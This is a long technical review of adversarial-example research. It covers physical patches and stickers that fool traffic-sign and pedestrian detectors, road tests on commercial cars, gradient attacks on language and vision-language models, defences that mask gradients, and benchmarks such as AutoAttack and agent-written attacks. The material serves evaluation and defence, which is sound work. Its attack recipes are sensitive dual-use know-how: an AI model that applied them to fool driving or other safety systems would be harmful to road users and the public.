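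Suppose a pattern has two colour values, and the attacker can change them by u and v, each between −1 and 1. The target's score rises by u + 0.5v when the pattern is seen from the front, and by −u + 0.5v when it is seen from the side. An attack on the front view alone sets both u and v to 1, which raises the score by 1.5 from the front but lowers it by 0.5 from the side. The average gradient over the two views is (0, 0.5), so expectation over transformation leaves u at 0 and sets v to 1, which raises the score by 0.5 from both views. To gain 1.5 from both, the attacker would need to make changes three times as large. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

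They then 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make Inception v3 classify it as a rifle, and a baseball with a pattern meant to make it classify the ball as an espresso. The simulated views included random rotations, lighting, camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Target class | Another wrong class | Correct |
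|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle ("rifle") | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball ("espresso") | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network classified unperturbed prints of both objects correctly. This is strong evidence that a perturbation can remain effective when the viewpoint changes, though for only two objects and a network whose weights the attackers knew. The evidence is weaker for changes in distance, because the simulated camera distance varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units. The method also gives no guarantee for views outside T.

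Athalye and colleagues predicted that a more exact model of the printer would allow smaller perturbations. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports this for flat pictures. With perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255, printing destroyed ordinary perturbations. When the attack computed its loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed version, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. The resulting images worked poorly in digital form, so the attack had evidently tailored them to the printing process.

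### Adversarial patches

An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can drop the limit on the size of each change and restrict the area instead. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of the picture completely:

maximise over p the average over x, l and t of log P(y* | A(p, x, l, t))

Here A rotates and scales the patch p according to t and pastes it onto the image x at location l. Averaging over many images makes the patch work in scenes the attacker has never seen.

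The linear cat classifier shows why a small area can be enough. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 lowered its score by 0.96. On a mid-grey picture, a patch can move each value it covers by 0.5, about sixteen times as far. An 8 × 8 patch covers 192 values, a sixteenth of the picture, so it also lowers the score by 0.96 (192 × 0.01 × 0.5).

In a demonstration, VGG16 labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed patch beside the banana, it labeled the photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence. Brown and colleagues think that classifiers learn to pick out the most salient object because they have to give a single label to pictures of several things, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. In line with this, the patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster. But on a third-party phone app, the patch worked only when it filled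 a large part of the image.

### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked two traffic-sign classifiers that they had trained themselves. Their objective was

minimise λ · ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + average over i of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ), y*)

The mask M restricts the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign, so that the result looks like graffiti. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. The images xᵢ include real photographs of signs taken in varying conditions and synthetic variations, because simulation alone might miss some physical effects. Tᵢ moves and rotates the perturbation along with the sign.

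For the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They then filmed some of the signs with a phone while driving towards them from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the network output the wrong sign they had chosen, which for the stop signs was a speed limit sign.

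| Sign and perturbation | Classifier trained on | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, poster over the whole sign | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Stop, abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop, graffiti-like stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not reported |
| Right turn, altered arrow | US signs | 73.3% | not reported |
| Stop, abstract stickers | German signs, US stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

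Each success rate from the stationary tests is based on 15 photographs, which the researchers cropped to the sign by hand. When the crop was partly random, the success rates of the abstract stickers fell to 70% and 60%.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected to the cropping because a tight crop, resized to a standard shape, removes most of the effect of distance and angle before the picture reaches the classifier. A detector's boxes are never that accurate, so the pattern would also have to work when shifted within the box. Lu and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

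They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object. Two months later, three of the same researchers did so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). Their attack worked on both detectors but needed large perturbations. In 2018, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues used expectation over transformation in *ShapeShifter* to make Faster R-CNN mistake stop signs for other objects. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported posters and stickers that hid objects from a later version of YOLO at distances of up to 30 feet.

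### Distance and simulation in recent tests

Recent attacks still depend on viewing conditions. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), a patch worn by a pedestrian worked best from straight ahead at 1 to 1.5 metres. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports close to 80% success for patches on traffic signs when the attacker knows the model, and less at longer distances, although the printed signs were only A4 size. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) tested road posters that make a detector report an object that isn't there. On recorded driving scenes, the posters worked best at 9 to 10 metres, because a closer camera may not capture the whole poster.

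Success in simulation doesn't fully carry over to physical objects either. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) designed camouflage for vehicles in a driving simulator and tested it on a 1:18 scale model. The camouflage succeeded 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the type of target model, which was less often than in simulation. In aerial tests, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) found that the type of patch that worked best on digital images generally wasn't the best on real vehicles.

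### Field tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, took attacks designed to hide traffic signs from detectors and tested them on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They drove each car at 5 miles per hour towards altered stop and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. The attacks came from three earlier papers, including Eykholt and colleagues', and the researchers generated them using two public detectors because the cars' own detectors are secret.

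Of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both on the stop-sign function of the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the original papers.

Part of the reason may be what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. They showed a sign to a parked car for a second, hid it for a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. If pᵢ is the chance that the attack works at moment i, and the moments are independent, then

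- hiding a sign succeeds with probability p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it;
- faking a sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), because it needs to work only once.

Over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment has a 35% chance of working at all ten, while a faking attack that works 10% of the time at each has a 65% chance of working at least once. When Wang and colleagues accounted for memorisation, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported range of roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

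But memorisation can't explain all the failed attacks on the road, because the one car that didn't memorise signs resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled did memorise them. The attacks' poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars probably matters at least as much.

The rest of the driving system can also compensate for a detector's errors. For example, tracking software keeps track of an object for a few seconds after the detector loses it. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) therefore argues for measuring outcomes such as collisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a finding that attacks can make a detector miss objects over 70% of the time without affecting the system as a whole.

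Attacks that create fake signs seem more dangerous than those that hide real ones. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design patterns that resemble logos or graffiti but that a car's recognition system mistakes for a chosen sign. They report 97% success on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, and an average of 83.3% across their physical tests. These figures are their own, and the commercial tests covered only two types of sign, but the contrast with the hiding attacks is what we would expect from memorisation.

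### Ranking word substitutions with gradients

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called its embedding. The loss is a smooth function of these numbers, so backpropagation gives its gradient gᵢ with respect to the embedding at position i. If e_a is the embedding of the current word and e_b that of a possible replacement, the linear approximation behind the fast gradient sign method gives

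change in loss ≈ (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ

For example, suppose gᵢ = (0.5, −1) and the current word's embedding is (1, 1). A replacement at (1.2, 0.7) should raise the loss by 0.2 × 0.5 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.4, and one at (0.6, 0.9) should lower it by 0.1. The attacker can score the whole vocabulary at every position this way, then test the most promising swaps on the model.

*HotFlip* (2017) introduced the idea for single characters. It represents each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that character's place in the alphabet. Substituting a character moves the 1, so the estimated effect is the difference between two entries of the gradient. Estimating the best single substitution takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network, as *White-to-Black* (2019) notes.

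The estimate is less reliable for text than for images. Pixel values are also discrete, but 120 and 121 look the same and have almost the same effect on the network. Words have no such close neighbours, so replacing one is a large change, and the gradient at the original word may be a poor predictor of the loss at the new one. The attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps either, because the points between two embeddings usually don't correspond to any word.

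Searching for combinations of swaps also takes a lot of computation. A sentence of 20 words with ten candidates for each has 200 possible single swaps, but about 48 million ways to change four words. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps only the K best sequences of changes after each step. Over r steps, the search takes on the order of K × r forward and backward passes, and it can miss changes that work only in combination.

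Text also has no simple counterpart to ε, since replacing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *OutFlip* (2021) describes a word-level version of HotFlip that requires the replacement to be similar to the original and the same part of speech. Such limits leave few candidates, and a survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), notes that under strict constraints HotFlip finds only a few adversarial examples with one or two changes.

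### Images as a way into language models

Models that accept pictures as well as text give the attacker a continuous input again. In a common design, an encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, which the language model processes alongside the word embeddings. Unlike word embeddings, which must be entries in a fixed vocabulary, these vectors shift slightly whenever a pixel does. An attacker who has the weights can backpropagate through the language model and the encoder to get the gradient for every pixel, then use projected gradient descent as on a classifier. The loss can measure the probability of a whole chosen description instead of a single class, and the attacker doesn't need to change the user's question.

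The same kind of attack can use a physical object. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) optimised a camouflage pattern over varying camera angles, much as expectation over transformation does. The attack succeeded 78% of the time at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres, where the camera captures less of the pattern's detail.

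## From 2017: defences that only hid the gradient

Defensive distillation stopped gradient attacks by shrinking the gradient to zero, but the adversarial examples still existed. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it explains why many defences looked strong at first but soon failed.

Suppose the owner of the linear cat classifier rounds every colour value to the nearest tenth before classifying a picture. Values of 0.52 and 0.521 both become 0.5, so a tiny change to the picture doesn't affect the score. The gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point. But the classifier is as fragile as before. If the attacker moves each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 in the direction given by the weights, about 31% of them cross a rounding threshold, and each of those changes by 0.1. The average change is still 0.031 per value, so the score falls by about 0.96 and the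 label becomes "dog".

### Three forms of masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguished three forms of masking and gave a countermeasure for each:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defence includes a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because the computation is numerically unstable. The attacker replaces that step with a smooth function when computing the gradient.
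- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices, such as resizing the picture by a random amount. A single gradient then describes a version of the network that the attacker may never meet again. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is expectation over transformation applied to the defence's own randomness.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, because backpropagation multiplies together one factor for each stage. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about 4 × 10¹⁷. The attacker writes the input as x = h(z), choosing an h whose outputs pass through the long computation unchanged, and then optimises z instead.

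Masking can also be accidental, as with the adaptive solvers of some neural ODEs.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masking. Each is a result that shouldn't occur if the white-box attack is working properly.

- One gradient step does better than many.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker could always run the black-box one.
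- An unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy down to 0%, even though the attacker could simply swap the picture for one of another class.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

These are signs of a bad attack, and the defence may not be the cause. Kurakin and colleagues saw the last sign when they attacked an ordinary undefended network with a single gradient step. A defence that shows none of the five signs may still be masking its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) points out that the list doesn't cover every case of masking, although researchers had started to treat it as a sufficient test.

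### Nine defences from one conference

To see how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masking. The new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets used in the original papers.

| Defence | Form of masking | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
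|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
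| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

(The budgets differ, so the rows aren't a ranking. Three of the defences also came in versions combined with adversarial training, which the table leaves out.)

Several of the original claims of robustness held up only because nobody had tried stronger attacks. The paper on activation pruning, which switches off units at random, tested only a single gradient step. The paper on random resizing called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible" and reported 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack it tried. Averaging the gradient over the random choices reduced that accuracy to zero. The paper on PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up the picture before classification, claimed 46% accuracy under attack. It dismissed an attack through the whole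 pipeline because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

Defense-GAN, which failed only partially, replaces each picture with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's outputs. A perfect version of the defence would leave these examples unchanged and so fail on them, which means the imprecision of the real search partly protected the classifier.

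### BPDA, and thermometer encoding step by step

The general method for getting around shattered gradients is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In backpropagation, the forward pass runs the network on the input and computes the loss, and the backward pass multiplies derivatives from the last layer to the first. BPDA leaves the forward pass unchanged, but in the backward pass it replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a similar function that has a usable derivative.

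The easiest case is a defence that returns nearly the same picture it received, such as JPEG compression or rounding to tenths. The attacker can then use the identity function, whose derivative is 1, as the substitute. In the cat example, the estimated gradient of the score is again w, and the attacker recovers the perturbation that lowers the score by 0.96.

The substitute for thermometer encoding is less obvious. Its inventors accepted the linear explanation of adversarial examples and wanted to break the linearity. They replaced every colour value x with a list of l entries, where entry k is 1 if x > k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A value of 0.69 gets the same code and 0.71 gets a seventh 1, so the code changes only in jumps, and its derivative between them is zero.

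The inventors therefore built an attack for discrete inputs. With an L-infinity budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, the encoded network kept 50% accuracy against it, and 80% after adversarial training with the same attack. But their own results included a warning sign, because a black-box attack did better than this white-box one. Adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding lowered accuracy from 80% to 67%.

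For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced entry k with

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1)

For x = 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and then four zeros. (Rounding these numbers up gives the true code. The paper has them rounded down, which must be a slip.) The derivative is 1 for the first six entries and 0 for the rest. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Encode the picture properly, run the network and compute the loss.
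2. Backpropagate to the encoded input, which gives a slope c₁, …, c₁₀ for each of the ten entries.
3. Multiply by the derivatives of the substitute. For this colour value, the estimated slope is c₁ + c₂ + … + c₆.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step and repeat.

The estimate is crude because the sum leaves out the slope of the seventh entry, which would switch on if the value rose from 0.66 to 0.71. BPDA therefore often needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients, but enough of the error averages out for the attack to work. Using the smooth substitute in the forward pass as well works far worse, and it failed completely against PixelDefend, because the attacker is then optimising against a different network.

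Without adversarial training, accuracy fell from the claimed 50% to 0%, and was only 1% at half the perturbation budget. With adversarial training, it fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% of an adversarially trained network without the encoding. The training examples came from the weak attack, so training did not make the network robust to a stronger one.

Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training. They noted that the original evaluation had already included tests for all five warning signs.

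### Thirteen more defences

Researchers concluded that they should test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed against the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. They tested hardly any defences this way in 2017 and about a third in 2018. By 2020 almost every new defence came with an adaptive evaluation.

Testing defences with adaptive attacks didn't help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness. The new attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques, so the problem was how people had applied the techniques. For example, some had reused an adaptive attack from an older paper without changing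 it to fit the new defence.

Another common fault was a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal. Suppose a defence rejects suspicious pictures, so the attacker has to fool both a classifier and a detector. Each has a score that is positive when the attacker has fooled it, and the attack maximises the sum. A picture that scores 10 on the classifier and −5 on the detector has a total of 5, but the detector rejects it. This total is still higher than the 2 for a picture that scores 1 on each and succeeds, so even perfect optimisation would favour the failed attack. Maximising the smaller of the two scores avoids the problem.

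One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, was explicitly intended to mask gradients. In each layer it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the others to zero. If k is 1, outputs of (3.0, 2.9) become (3.0, 0), but a slight change to (2.9, 3.0) gives (0, 3.0). The network's predictions change abruptly as the input varies, so an attacker can infer little about nearby inputs from the gradient at one point. Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying black-box attacks on such functions.

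They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, for the same reason as thermometer encoding.

### The defenders' complaint

Defenders can fairly reply that designing an adaptive attack means reading a paper and its code, guessing where the weakness lies, and writing and tuning code that may be useless for anything else. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can automate this process. They also admit that earlier attack papers usually showed only the final successful attack, not how it was found, which made the skill hard to learn.

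The work also has no obvious end. Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker has to find only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists. Even if a defence withstands five attacks, a sixth might succeed, so reviewers can always ask for another. A certificate would prove that no attack within a given perturbation budget can succeed, but in 2020 certified defences were not competitive on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

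### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offered a compromise called AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that anyone can run without choosing settings.

The first two attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step length automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks the loss at fixed checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, it halves the step length and returns to the best point so far. It does the same if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step length was not changed there. Each run has 100 steps.

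One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − z_rival) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, z_rival is the highest score among the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 100, which is roughly what distillation did, gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Scaling up the scores therefore doesn't make the gradient vanish, as it does with cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss and aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn.

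The loss matters more than the step length. Across 43 networks, with cross-entropy as the loss, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Auto-PGD with even the untargeted form of the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point where the label changes, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search with 5,000 queries.

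A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. If one attack breaks pictures 1 to 3 out of ten and another breaks pictures 3 to 5, robust accuracy is 70% under either attack alone but at most 50% under all four. The table gives the robust accuracy under each attack of four CIFAR-10 defences: adversarial training, k-winners-take-all, a 2019 defence by Matan Atzmon and colleagues, and a 2020 defence by Tianyu Pang and colleagues.

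| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

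Against adversarial training that did not hide the gradient, the three gradient attacks had nearly the same success rate and Square Attack was the weakest. Against each of the other three defences, at least one attack failed badly. Against k-winners-take-all, FAB found no adversarial examples, and Square Attack, which uses random search, did better than every gradient attack, which is the second warning sign.

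Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for 8. A variant that averages over repeated runs also lowered every reported figure for a set of randomised defences.

The ensemble became the standard because a defender can run it in an afternoon, different defenders get comparable results, and nobody can weaken it through poor tuning, accidentally or deliberately. But Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test.

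### RobustBench and its leader in 2026

A fixed test invites defences that happen to defeat that test. RobustBench, the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack, tries to prevent this with rules about what it accepts. Croce and colleagues require that a model

- has gradients with respect to its input that are generally not zero;
- gives the same output every time, with no randomness;
- doesn't run an optimisation loop when it classifies a picture.

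These correspond roughly to the three forms of masking. The maintainers call adaptive evaluations very useful but time-consuming, "and not standardized by definition". They argue that AutoAttack usually gives an accurate estimate for models that obey the rules. They still accept results from better attacks, and rank models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 was WideResNet-94-16, a very large residual network from 2024 trained with 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under attack. The comparable figure under attack for Mądry and colleagues' network is 44.04%. Adversarial training has therefore improved a great deal, but about one image in four still fails under perturbations that people can hardly see. Defended models also tend to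 be less accurate on clean images. Bunzel calculates that the 98 defended models for this setting average 87.5% on clean images, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended classifier.

The second-place entry, MeanSparse, shows why the rules aren't quite enough. It takes the leading network after training and adds an operator that removes each internal feature's small variations around its average. This raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, which would have been the record, and the leaderboard's automatic check did not flag the result as unreliable. But, like rounding, the operator has zero gradient where it removes variations. Auto-PGD with BPDA lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the operator. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, with 44.78% under AutoAttack, 42.25% with BPDA, and 42.66% for the original network. Bunzel,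 using the AutoAttack figures, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model for CIFAR-10.

### A new defence and a familiar result

A much larger claim failed in 2024. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a classifier that takes in noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. It did well under AutoAttack. Perturbations made against it also looked to people like the target class, which suggested the network had learned something closer to human vision. A few months later, Jie Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported that the random noise and the way of combining predictions masked the gradient. Using standard adaptive techniques, they reduced robust accuracy from 62% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 1% on CIFAR-100. The defence's randomness would have broken RobustBench's second rule.

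*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes this history as a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken. It concludes that even the defences that survive have serious limits. Adversarial training, for instance, scales poorly to large models and protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training.

Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested whether the course of an attack shows if its result can be trusted. The experiment compared two small networks adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. During a 20-step PGD attack, their average losses rose along similar curves and ended at 0.388 and 0.440. But at a budget of 0.2, their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss does not measure robustness.

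The comparison of loss curves is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks had almost the same robust accuracy, 72.98% and 75.26%, so we would expect similar curves. The measurements of gradient direction are more useful. At the start of the attack, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.758 for the first network and 0.198 for the second, which was more robust. Gradients that change direction quickly are therefore not proof of masking. The study used only one small architecture and didn't run AutoAttack.

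### Automating the adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks can now be tested. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a language-model agent a defence's paper and code, and ask it to write a program that produces adversarial images. They searched 612,495 papers and found 211 distinct defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after a few hours of work, so the benchmark contains 51 implementations from 46 papers. Another 24 implementations come from a Google self-study course, which rewrote published defences to be as short and clear as possible.

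The agents do far better on the exercises than on researchers' own code. In the July 2025 conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real implementations, and an ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. In the March version, the best agent had broken 21% of the real implementations. These models are now more than a year old, and newer agents would probably score higher.

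Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training. This probably didn't help the models much in early 2025, since Carlini and colleagues found that even giving an agent the attack paper did not significantly improve its success. They also warn that an agent's success doesn't conclusively refute a defence, because they may have run the defence with poor settings.

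Agents like these could greatly reduce the effort adaptive attacks take, but they don't establish when a defence has been tested enough. If agents that break 37% of defences fail to break a new one, its designer has learned very little about whether it is robust.

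## From 2018: proofs and measurements on whether fragility can be avoided

A successful attack shows that one classifier is fragile, but not that every classifier must be. From 2018, several groups tried to prove whether fragility is avoidable, mostly for artificial data simple enough to analyse. Others trained hundreds of networks and extrapolated from the results.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

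Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, used data spread evenly over the surfaces of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to predict which sphere a point is on. A point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it perfectly.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they ran projected gradient descent along the surface of the inner sphere, they found errors at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

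In high dimensions, a classifier's errors can be rare and still lie close to most points. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.045 for n = 500. Nearly all of the surface therefore lies close to the equator, where the first coordinate is zero. If the errors form a cap around the pole that covers 1% of the surface, the cap begins at a height of about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104, because a random point's first coordinate is roughly normally distributed and exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. A typical point has to move only about 0.104 to reach the cap. In three dimensions, a cap covering the same share would begin at a height of 0.98, far from most points.

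The cap is also the best case for the defender. By a classical result, the isoperimetric inequality, no other error set of the same size is farther from the average point. So for any classifier with an error rate of μ on the inner sphere,

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. To double the distance from 0.104 to 0.208, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three designs, and all of them stayed close to this limit.

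The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, which training can produce here. A network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. With only a million examples, it got 325 of the boundary's 500 coefficients wrong, although its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the two spheres, using the fact that random points on the smaller sphere are closer together than those on the larger one.

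### From the sphere to photographs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, showed that the argument works even without existing errors, because the regions of the other classes can take their place. If a classifier gives the label c to at most half of the sphere, the other labels cover at least half, and the isoperimetric inequality puts nearly every point close to them. A random member of class c is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within a distance of ε, with a probability of at least

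1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. If two classes each fill half of a sphere in 500 dimensions, V is 2, and the formula gives about 90% for ε = 0.1. But if a class is confined to a twentieth of the sphere, V is at least 20 and the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

Images occupy a cube rather than a sphere, because every colour value lies between 0 and 1. For the L2 norm, Shafahi and colleagues' bound becomes

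1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class in the cube. If every colour value were random and independent of the rest, U would be 1, and more than 99.9% of images would have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. Natural images are nothing like this, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Suppose that a class of CIFAR-10 pictures merely kept each of its 3,072 values within half of the full range. U would then be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the guarantee would begin only at an ε of about 18, compared with the usual L2 budget of 0.5. For an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the same formula guarantees nothing even when U is 1.

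Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the spread of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They proved that enlarging MNIST digits by repeating each pixel doesn't change how robust the best possible classifier can be, relative to the length of the image vector. (Tanay and Griffin had found the same for linear classifiers.) They then compared digits enlarged to 3,136 inputs with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attributed part of this to a lower limit on robustness for CIFAR-10, whose images are more varied. That is plausible, but nobody can measure U for real photographs, and the networks may have been further from their limit on the harder task.

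Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed more realistically that a generator with Lipschitz constant L produces each image from d normally distributed random numbers. Normal data also obey an isoperimetric inequality, so if no class makes up more than half of the data, a change of length 2L can move at least 83% of images into another class. A typical image has a length of at least √(d − 1), after suitable scaling. With L = 1 and d = 10,000, the change would be about 2% of the image's length. The theorem also applies to people, so if they really are immune to such small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both this smooth and this high-dimensional.

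The same assumption helps explain transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a small share δ of images, the guarantee that a single perturbation fools both is weaker by only 2δ.

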